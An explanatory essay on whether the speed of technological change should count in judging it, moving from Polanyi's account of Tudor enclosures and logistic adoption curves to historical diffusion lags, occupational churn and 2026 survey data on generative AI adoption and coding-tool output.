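# Should the speed of change count when we judge a transformative technology?

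## What it means to judge a technology by its speed

A technology's endpoint is the state it finally brings about, such as the share of work that machines end up doing. Countries can reach the same endpoint at very different speeds, one in five years and another in fifty, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether that difference should count for or against the technology. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) gave a classic argument that it should. His example was a change in farming, the enclosure of English land under the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs.

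### Polanyi and the enclosures

Before enclosure, many English villagers farmed strips in large open fields and shared rights over common land. Lords hedged this land off and in many places converted it from crops to sheep pasture. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supplied a cloth trade that prepared the way for the cotton industry and the Industrial Revolution. But sheep farming needed few workers. Where pasture replaced crops, landlords pulled down houses, and families lost their work and part of the local food supply.

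He argued that the fate of those families depended on how fast landlords evicted people and how fast other work appeared. Spinning and weaving were spreading through the countryside and could employ some of the evicted, but only gradually. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, adding that a government often can't control the direction of a change but may well be able to influence its rate.

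On Polanyi's account, the Crown used that influence from the 1490s to the 1640s. An act of 1488 (some historians date it to 1489) required holders of farms larger than twenty acres to maintain the houses and buildings needed for tillage. A proclamation of 1514, which Tudor Times' *The English Wool Trade* also describes, ordered that land ploughed at the start of Henry VII's reign be returned to crops. These measures didn't stop enclosure, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that they had been futile. Polanyi replied that a law can slow a trend without stopping it, and that this may have been the purpose. He thought that without these measures, enclosure might have happened fast enough to ruin the country before the benefits came.

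As logic the reply is sound. As history it is shakier. He conceded himself that the laws never seem to have obstructed enclosure seriously: landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. Tudor Times judges that the 1488 act had little effect. Li (2018), writing in a student journal, reaches the same verdict on all the anti-enclosure laws up to 1549, the year in which a run of enclosure riots culminated in Kett's Rebellion. David Hume had already drawn this conclusion in the eighteenth century, in a remark that Electric Scotland reports. Parliament kept renewing the laws, so presumably nobody was carrying them out. (That inference is weak by itself, since parliaments also renew laws that work.)

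Enforcement seems to have risen and fallen with the price of corn. According to TLIO's *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*, a page on a land-rights campaign site, good harvests in 1619 led the government to pardon offenders, and in 1624 Parliament repealed all but two of the acts. When prices rose again, justices in five Midland counties received orders to remove every enclosure of the previous two years. If the Crown slowed enclosure, it did so intermittently, not through the consistent policy that Polanyi described.

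Economic historians have a larger disagreement with Polanyi about whether Tudor England had a market economy. He held that it did not, and that nobody could count on new jobs for the evicted because new jobs follow reliably only in a market economy. Hejeebu and McCloskey (2004), in *Polanyi and the History of Capitalism*, answer that English land markets operated on a large scale from the fourteenth century, when half the peasantry already worked for wages. Gregory Clark, in The New York Sun's *Reconsiderations*, writes that there was a large class of landless wage laborers as early as 1200. Clark has also questioned how much the poor had to lose. He and Anthony Clark used the land records of parish charities to estimate how much of England was common land. *Enclosure of the English Commons* reports their estimates as perhaps a third in 1500 and about 27 percent by 1600, with only about 4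 percent open to people who held no land. Historians also dispute the cause of enclosure. Bradley, in *The Enclosures in England*, blamed exhausted soil rather than the price of wool, and if that is right, some of the farms that the Crown was protecting were failing anyway.

These objections imply that the catastrophe was smaller and that evicted people were more likely to be able to find work without help. The speed of enclosure relative to the speed at which people could adjust still matters, because even in a good labor market people need time to find a new job and learn it. But Polanyi didn't estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, so his case illustrates the argument without proving it.

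### Three speeds

Karl Polanyi could speak of a single rate of change because enclosing a field for sheep and evicting its tenants were nearly the same act. Most technologies involve three separate rates. Capability progress is how fast the technology improves. Adoption, or diffusion, is how fast it spreads among the people, firms or countries that could use it. Disruption is how fast jobs and habits change.

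Disruption is broader than displacement, which is the loss of a job or occupation because a technology or a competitor now does the work. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster applies the term "disruption" to social relations, institutions and basic concepts as well. For example, the mechanical ventilator unsettled the distinction between being dead and being alive. Ventilators did this without becoming household devices, so this kind of disruption need not keep pace with adoption.

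AI at work in 2026 shows how much the speeds of development, adoption and disruption can differ. Developers release stronger models every few months. Adoption is slower. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it. Economists who spoke to Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve attributed the pace of adoption to employers, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Disruption was slower still. In July, Rinehart (2026), in *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace*, found effects in narrow categories of work but no transformation of the wider economy.

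A person who complains that AI is moving too fast could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy. Careful analysts also conflate them. In one chart, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts participants in the debate over AI and jobs partly by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably, treating capability and diffusion as one question. Those who expect this to take more than ten years cite both brittle models and friction inside organizations. Better models would fix the brittleness but might not reduce the friction.

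Slow disruption today is also poor evidence that disruption will stay slow. In the first version of *Too Fast to Adjust*, from February 2026, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati points out that steam power transformed manufacturing only when firms rearranged their factories around it, long after its invention. He also cites Henry Ford, who reorganized the Highland Park plant around a moving assembly line in 1913–14. Within eighteen months, output per worker had tripled and annual worker turnover had reached 370 percent.

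### The adoption curve

Adoption is the easiest of the three speeds to put into a formula. It typically starts slowly, accelerates, and levels off, which gives a graph in the shape of an S. The standard version is the logistic curve. Let *a* be adoption as a fraction of its final level, so that *a* = 1 at the endpoint even if the endpoint is far short of everybody. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\,a\,(1-a)$$

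The factor *a* makes adoption grow faster the more users there already are, and the factor (1 − *a*) slows it as the people still to be won over run out. The speed parameter κ (kappa) sets the pace of the whole process. Starting from an initial level *a*₀, adoption after *t* years is

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-a_0}{a_0}\,e^{-\kappa t}}$$

The usual summary of such a curve is the 10-to-90 time, the number of years adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. The ratio of adopters to those still to come, *a*/(1 − *a*), grows exponentially at the rate κ. It rises from 1/9 at 10 percent to 9 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/κ, or 14.6 years when κ = 0.30 and 4.4 years when κ = 1.0.

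*Too fast to adjust*, the November revision of Levy Yeyati's (2026) paper, compares a slow and a fast path of automation. In its main scenario, automation eventually takes over 35 percent of labor tasks, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. Both paths then displace the same total, 31.5 percent of the workforce. Each follows a logistic curve, which is steepest at the halfway point. The yearly rate there is κ/4 times the 35 percent ceiling, where κ is the speed of adoption, so the slow path displaces at most about 2.6 percent of the workforce in a year and the fast path 8.75 percent.

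The 10-to-90 time leaves out the slow start. At κ = 0.30, adoption takes another eight years to climb from 1 to 10 percent. Before that there is also the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. Levy Yeyati notes that κ reflects the combined decisions of many firms and that regulation or public purchasing can change it. A more serious limitation for AI is that the formula treats the final level as fixed. If capabilities keep improving while firms are adopting, that level changes too, and a firm that has finished adopting one model may have to start again with the next.

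### Four answers

Suppose forty families live on land that its owner wants for sheep, and the nearest cloth town can take in two new families a year. If the owner clears one holding a year, the clearance takes forty years and every family finds a place. If the owner clears the whole village in two years, four families find places in that time and thirty-six are still waiting. Either way, the land ends up as the same pasture. The question of what, if anything, is worse about the fast clearance has four answers.

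One claim is that the speed is bad in itself. We can test whether anybody believes this by supposing that the owner houses and pays the thirty-six families until their turn comes, so that nobody loses any income. Those who still object must think, as some conservative philosophers do, that people have some claim to a way of life that changes no faster than they can follow. The loss of the village can't be their reason, because slow clearance over forty years destroys it too.

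Polanyi's own answer concerns the thirty-six. Reaching the same endpoint faster does more harm, because people lose their places faster than new ones open. In a modern economy the limit is adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers who can be retrained and placed in new work each year. This answer assumes that capacity cannot grow as fast as the need for it. If the town could take twenty families a year, the quick clearance would leave nobody waiting. Capacity also varies with the technology. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) found that the labor market adjusted faster to new manufacturing technology than to computers, because manufacturing called for skills closer to those workers already had. A government that accepts Polanyi's answer could try to increase capacity instead of slowing the technology.

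Both of these answers take the endpoint as given. Another worry is that people may be heading for the wrong one, and that speed removes the chance to find out in time. Polanyi mentions seventeenth-century Spain, where too many sheep eroded soil that never recovered. An owner who clears one holding a year will notice the erosion on the first few fields and can stop, while one who clears the whole village in two years will notice it only when all the land is already under sheep. The same applies to laws and customs, which tend to trail behind new machines (sociologists call this cultural lag). On this view, slower change can lead to a better outcome, which is a much larger claim than that it reduces the harm along the way. It also requires more, because the damage has to show while it is still reversible, and somebody has to be watching and able to act on it.

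The last answer is that speed is irrelevant once all the benefits and harms are counted. People who hold this view add up the wool, the lost harvests, the years of waiting and the ruined soil, each at the date when it occurs, and choose the path with the better total. They can agree that haste does damage, but they think haste itself adds nothing further once that damage is counted. They also count the benefit of getting the gains sooner, which the other answers tend to leave out. On the fast path, the pasture is complete in year two instead of year forty.

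Polanyi attacked a cruder version of this view, which excuses any transition because things turned out well in the long run. He wanted observers to treat an immediate harm as the final effect until someone produced evidence of recovery. That seems too strong, because it puts the whole burden of proof on one side. Getting benefits decades late is also a loss, and he asked for no similar presumption in their favor. Levy Yeyati counts both sides by calculating the break-even gain, the rise in productivity at which the earlier benefits of a fast transition just cover its extra costs. The thirty-six families are among the costs in this kind of count, so a person can accept both Polanyi's answer and the totals answer.

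Judging by totals ignores who bears the losses. The total can favor the quick clearance even when the landlord gets all the wool and the thirty-six families do all the waiting. Levy Yeyati's welfare measure gives displaced workers no extra weight, as he says openly, and anyone who thinks they deserve some will want a slower pace than his totals imply.

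## How quickly earlier technologies spread

For most of the past two centuries, new technologies took decades to reach most of the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. Newer technologies have arrived much sooner. But countries still differ widely in how heavily they use a technology once they have it, and the jobs people do have not changed faster even though technologies arrive sooner.

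### Adoption lags

Few countries recorded when somebody first used a telephone there. They did record the number of telephones each year, and Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting date from the shape of such series. In their model, use grows very quickly just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steady trend. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write this kind of curve in a simplified form as

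$$y(t) = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount in use, τ is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term adds β₃/(*t* − τ − *D*) to the growth rate, so the extra growth is ten times as large five years after arrival as it is fifty years after. If a country's curve is still flattening noticeably, the technology must have arrived recently. The constant β₁ raises or lowers the whole curve, and economists use it to estimate how heavily the country uses the technology.

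For merchant steamships and motorships, the method gives a starting date of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates best fit each country's curve and can be far from the date of its first ship. Japan, for example, had steamships decades before 1901. The model fits Japan's record badly because the Second World War destroyed almost its entire merchant fleet.

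In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average adoption lag is 47 years and the median is 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, its average lag was 4.3 years shorter. This rate is almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers.

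Part of this trend may be an artefact. The data end in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn used a country's figures for a technology only if they covered more than ten years. A country that took up the internet twenty years after its invention could not be in the sample, and leaving out such late adopters makes lags for the newest technologies look shorter than they were. But this can't explain the trend among older technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds that average lags fell from 130 years for the mechanical spindles of 1779 to 36 years for the harvester of 1912, and the harvester has had most of a century to spread.

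Comin and Hobijn calculate that each extra year of lag in adopting technologies lowers a country's income per person by about 2 percent, so a country that adopts everything twenty years after the United States ends up about a third poorer. On this basis, differences in lags account for at least a quarter of the income gaps between countries. The calculation assumes that late adoption causes low income, although poverty surely delays adoption as well.

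### Early arrival and shallow use

Comin and Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured both the lag and the depth of use. Lags shrank by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention in non-Western countries and by about 0.8 percent in Western ones, so the two groups converged. But the newer the technology, the further non-Western countries fell behind the West in how much they used it. The average country used a technology at 47 percent of the Western level, with about 83 percent for spindles but only 27 percent for cars.

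When Comin and Mestieri put these two trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries widened by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality. Adoption lags caused much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and shallow use caused much of it in the twentieth.

They don't try to explain why depth diverged. Their model allows for several obstacles, including interest groups that get governments to restrict a technology, a lack of roads for cars, and scarce credit, but they don't estimate how much each one matters. A plausible explanation is that a few wealthy importers are enough to bring a technology into a country, while heavy use requires roads, repair shops and many customers who can pay. The large gap in cars fits this explanation.

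Fink and colleagues have since added mobile networks and clean energy, for a total of 31 technologies. The average lag across them is 41 years, but it is 2 years for 4G networks and 56 for solar power. They find that the gap in depth has closed for mobile networks, and that developing economies are at 135 percent of the advanced economies' level for 4G. But that figure counts everyone who lives within range of a 4G signal, including people who don't own a phone that can use it.

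Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a technology's spread no longer followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve once they counted how much each adopter used it. A 10-to-90 time can therefore make a transition look finished while use is still growing.

### Steam, electricity and the farm

James Watt developed his steam engine in 1765. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) finds that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and that its effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The main obstacle was that early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal for the power they delivered, so a mill on a good river had little reason to switch. According to Crafts, steam reached its potential only when high-pressure engines came into use after 1850.

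Electric motors were useful long before they were widely used, and factories held them back. The economic historian Paul David made this the standard example of slow diffusion in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Edison's light bulb dates from 1879. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports from David's article that by the turn of the century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Even in the early 1920s, only half of factory capacity was electric, according to *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025).

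In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand close to a shaft, regardless of the order of the work. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, a summary of David's argument, notes that this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The gain came when each machine got its own motor, which let owners do without the shafts, build light single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners whose old buildings were still sound had little reason to pull them down, which helps to explain the delay. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply only after the First World War, about forty years after the light bulb.

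Farm machinery spread slowly for a mixture of these reasons. Steam-powered machines existed in the early 1800s, but Deming and colleagues date steam threshing on farms to the 1860s. It raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold but took another half-century to spread. Threshing fills only a few weeks of the year, and steam engines were too heavy and expensive for most other field work. Deming and colleagues consider mechanization complete only after tractor makers adopted the internal combustion engine in the late 1910s and early 1920s. That date fits grain better than cotton, which Southern growers were still mechanizing after the Second World War.

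Seeds can spread faster than machines because farmers buy them every year and can try them on one field. Hybrid corn is the classic case. Fink and colleagues trace the study of diffusion curves to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid corn through the American Midwest. Most of the delay came before the first sale, because breeders had to develop seed that suited each region.

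Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. After approval, modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of cotton land in the United States and five years in South Africa, where approval was simpler.

### How fast work changed

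None of these figures shows how quickly people had to change jobs. Deming and colleagues tackled this question with American census and survey data going back to 1880. They sorted all jobs into 20 occupational groups and calculated what they call churn. If *s*ᵢ is the share of all employment in group *i*, churn over a decade is

$$C = \sum_i \left| s_i(t+10) - s_i(t) \right|$$

Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of jobs, while business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to churn. Because other groups gain whatever share one group loses, churn counts each shift twice. Churn of 20 points therefore means that at least a tenth of all jobs would have to switch groups to turn the old distribution into the new one.

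By this measure, the American job market was most turbulent from 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars took over from railroads. The calmest period in the record was 1990 to 2017, when personal computers and the internet reached new countries faster than almost any earlier technology.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, had reached a similar result with a longer series. Its *False Alarmism* (2017) measures churn in each decade by comparing each occupation's growth with the growth of all jobs, adding up the absolute differences, and dividing the total by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. Churn was above 50 percent in the 1850s and 1860s, stayed above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980, and dropped to 14 percent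 in the 2000s.

ITIF sorted all these jobs into the occupational categories of 1950, which are bound to miss some newer kinds of work. When it repeated the analysis for the years since 1950 using the 2010 categories, churn in the 2000s came out higher, at 18 percent, but still far below the 46 percent of the 1960s.

High churn can also occur when few people lose work. In ITIF's main measure, an occupation counts as declining if it grows by 4 percent while all jobs grow by 10 percent. The labor force grew by more than 40 percent a decade in the nineteenth century, so an occupation could count as declining without losing any workers. Much of the early turnover came from the settlement of the West and the end of slavery, which were not technological changes. Shrinking occupations lost the most jobs in the 1940s, when the losses equaled almost 9 percent of employment.

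Sometimes a job lasted a whole working lifetime after the invention that would eliminate it. Self-service elevators date from the 1920s, but the number of American elevator operators kept growing, reached 114,473 in 1950, and fell to almost nothing only by 1990.

These measures of churn register a change only when employment moves between occupations, so they miss changes within a job, which can be large even when its title stays the same. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since large language models appeared, American workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have been switching jobs less but switching activities within their jobs more.

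The period of low churn also seems to have ended. When Deming and colleagues extended their last decade to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, and science and technology jobs grew quickly. But the churn figure covers twelve years instead of ten, which allows more time for change, and it includes the pandemic. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last.

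### Is change accelerating?

People who say that change keeps accelerating are right about arrival. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has been shrinking for two hundred years. That trend is nearly over, because a lag can't fall below zero. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, the lag of six or seven years for the internet, invented in 1983, would reach zero for inventions from around 2000. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, which is about what the old trend would predict. Any further acceleration has to come from deeper use or from faster changes in work, and American occupations changed more slowly in the computer age than before it.

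Sceptics doubt that even adoption has sped up much. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* points out that radio went from 10 percent of American households in 1925 to 68 percent a decade later, and that television reached half of them within eight years of going on sale. Home robots, 3D printers and virtual-reality headsets spread much more slowly. ITIF adds that the telephone spread slowly partly because most Americans were poor when it appeared, whereas most households today have some money to spare for gadgets.

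The point about income is sound, so adoption times from different centuries are not directly comparable. The examples are weaker evidence, because enthusiasts pick technologies that caught on, ITIF picks some that didn't, and neither set is a fair sample. Radio also spread more slowly than it sounds. Measured against all households, it took about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, which is no faster than the slow path in Levy Yeyati's comparison. His fast path is more than three times as quick. Homes buying radios differ from firms automating tasks, but the comparison suggests how unusual the fast path would be.

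ITIF prefers to compare how fast technologies develop, and argues that they developed at least as fast in the early twentieth century as they do now. American factories made 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923. But those numbers reflect how many cars people bought and are weak evidence of how fast cars improved. ITIF also cites slow growth in productivity and patents. Yet an earlier ITIF article, *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, warns that both are poor measures, because productivity figures depend on prices and patents vary enormously in importance. The patent count was also rising by 3.8 percent a year, which would double it in under twenty years. The sceptics have shown that earlier generations also lived through very rapid change, but not that capability progress is no faster now.

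Charts of "years to 50 million users" are the most popular evidence that technologies are spreading faster, but also the weakest. They compare the telephone, radio, television and a series of apps, and show shorter times for the more recent ones. WIPO makes a similar comparison between the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month.

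A fixed number of users is much harder to reach in a small population. The whole United States had about 50 million people in 1880, four years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. What people needed in order to join differs even more. A telephone subscriber needed a device, a wire to the house and an exchange at the other end. ChatGPT's early users needed only a free account, because they already had a computer or phone and the internet already existed. WIPO itself attributes ChatGPT's speed to this existing infrastructure. If the chart included the time it took to spread computers and networks, ChatGPT's bar would be much longer. Technologies that need their own equipment still spread slowly. WIPO notes that solar panels took more than half a century to reach even 1 percent of their market.

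In these charts, a person who tries an app once also counts the same as a household that pays for a telephone line and uses it every day. By that standard, electricity spread quickly too. By 1900, millions of Americans had ridden an electric streetcar or walked under an electric street lamp, but electric motors still drove less than a twentieth of the machinery in the country's factories.

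## How quickly AI is spreading

In August 2026, 61 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), but workers spent only about 5 percent of their working hours using it. Both figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents a series of surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Firms, output and jobs have changed less than the number of users might suggest.

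### People and hours

In the first of these surveys, in August 2024, 45 percent of adults used generative AI and 33 percent of workers used it for their jobs. Bick and colleagues report that by May 2026 these shares had risen to 62 percent of adults and 45 percent of workers. Work use then fell to 40.5 percent in August, roughly where it had been the previous November. Recent rounds covered about 3,500 workers each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than four points. Summer holidays may have contributed.

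An earlier dip of this kind did not become a lasting decline. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which the largest American companies seemed to be using AI less. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share of those companies using AI had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

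Worldwide use is much lower. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter, up from 16.3 percent a quarter earlier. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent. According to Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*, the average was 27.5 percent in developed regions and 15.4 percent elsewhere, and the gap was widening. ChatGPT had users almost everywhere within days of its release, so the gap is almost entirely in how many people use AI rather than when it arrived.

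Microsoft's figure for the United States is 31.3 percent, half of what the American surveys show. Microsoft infers use from data on its own products and adjusts for people the data doesn't cover. Bick and colleagues ask people directly whether they use AI, and someone who has tried a chatbot twice may well say yes.

Regular use at work is harder to measure. Surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the share of workers who had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners that found only 28 percent using AI at least weekly. Bick and colleagues survey people online, which may attract heavier computer users, though they weight the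 answers to match the population.

Hours of use give more information about AI's spread than the number of users does. In August 2026, American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working time using generative AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1 percent. In a forty-hour week, that averages about two hours of use and fifty minutes saved per worker. Among only the workers who use AI, the averages are roughly five hours of use and two hours saved. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar estimates. Of the workers who had used AI in the past week, 31 percent thought it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved less than one.

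These are all people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial in 2025, Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but that doesn't make people better at guessing how long a task would have taken without them.

Generative AI reached about 44 percent of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, measured from the first mass-market product of each. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), find an even larger lead when they also count use outside work. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because AI could spread on computers that workers already had.

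Chatbot conversations offer another way to track adoption. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by type of work. In a 2025 edition, Anthropic found that AI was spreading faster than twentieth-century technologies had, but that its use was similarly concentrated in a few places and tasks. Conversation records don't depend on people's memories of what they did, but they leave out everyone who uses another product or none, and they rarely reveal a user's occupation. Bick and colleagues add that classifying chats by content puts too many of them into generic activities common to dozens of occupations. Anthropic has since begun to ask users directly about their work, in a survey that its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces.

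### Firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. Until November 2025, the question covered only the use of AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then widened it to any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to between 17 and 18 percent. Nobody has asked the old question since, though it came closer to what most people mean by using AI in production, so the last official figure for production is a year old.

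Under the Census Bureau's wider question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the Census data tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later in October, an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again, from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". Firms seem to have understood the new wording, since the next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

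Even firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the Bureau's records, finds that 57 percent of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions.

Other sources give much higher numbers. Ramp, a business-spending company, found that 55.9 percent of its customers paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of all businesses, which overstates AI use because Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that payment data also miss free tools and don't prove that anyone uses what the firm has bought. He cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but more than a third of those respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in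 revenue.

### Why surveys of firms and workers disagree

Estimates of AI adoption from careful American surveys ranged from 18 to 78 percent at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the Census survey with Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of workers and a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The table adds the employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

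| Whom the figure describes | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each counted once | Businesses (Census) | 18% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | Businesses (Census) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | Executives (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |

Allen thinks the main reason is firm size. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than fifty employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

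Surveys can correctly report different rates of AI adoption for the same place, depending on whether they count firms, the workers those firms employ, or the workers who use AI themselves. In a town with ninety-nine firms of ten people each and one firm of a thousand, suppose the large firm and seventeen of the small ones use AI. Only 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 59 percent of the town's workers. If half the people at those firms use AI themselves, a survey of workers will put adoption at 29 percent.

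Firm size can't explain the whole difference. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the 78 percent that executives report. Respondents also probably don't all mean the same thing by using AI, because 41 percent of workers use it while only 32 percent work at firms that say they do. Some workers must be using AI at firms that told the Census they had not.

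Allen suggests several reasons for this. Businesses answering the Census may have only substantial uses in mind, and about a tenth say they don't know. Employees sometimes use chatbots without telling anyone. Executives, on the other hand, may feel pressure to say that their firm is keeping up. The Census figure therefore probably understates contact with AI, but it may be the better guide to whether firms have changed how they work, which matters more for output and jobs.

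### The pace so far

The logistic curve gives a rough way to compare this pace with the two paths in Levy Yeyati's model. If adoption rises from *a*₁ to *a*₂ in *t* years, the speed parameter is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{a_2}{1-a_2} - \ln\frac{a_1}{1-a_1}\right]$$

If every worker will eventually use AI on the job, the rise from 33 to 45 percent between August 2024 and May 2026 gives κ = 0.29. At that rate, use would take 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, almost exactly as in Levy Yeyati's slow path. Using the lower August 2026 figure as the endpoint raises that time to 27 years. The Census figures for firms, which rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in less than eleven months, give κ = 0.50 and a time of about nine years, between the slow and fast paths.

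A calculation from two points is crude, and the result depends on what share of workers will eventually use AI. If only 60 percent ever find a use for it, the same rise from 33 to 45 percent implies a 10-to-90 time of under nine years. Levy Yeyati also models handing tasks over to AI, which is a much stronger condition than using it. Still, all of these estimates are much longer than the 4.4 years of his fast path.

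### From code to finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, use it heavily and leave detailed records of their work, so software is a good place to check whether the hours AI saves lead to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of the study were probably using AI privately.

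One study compares three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Newer agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and the most recent ones take a task and work on it alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding those that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

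Much less of this reached users. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The drop is even larger when measured from lines of code instead of commits. By themselves, the agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests (changes submitted for a colleague's review) by 65 percent, and releases by 20 percent.

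Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to the stages that people still perform. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product, and prepare the release. They estimate how easily extra code can substitute for this human effort with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard form of such a model, the output *Y* of a stage depends on the incoming work *U* and the human effort *H*:

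$$Y = \left[\alpha\,U^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\,H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Their estimate is σ = 0.25, which makes the inner exponents −3. If incoming work and human effort have equal weight (α = ½) and both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers can't get through any more. The example shows why a huge gain at one stage can nearly disappear by the end, but its numbers aren't a forecast, because real software passes through several such stages and the agents also help with some of the later ones.

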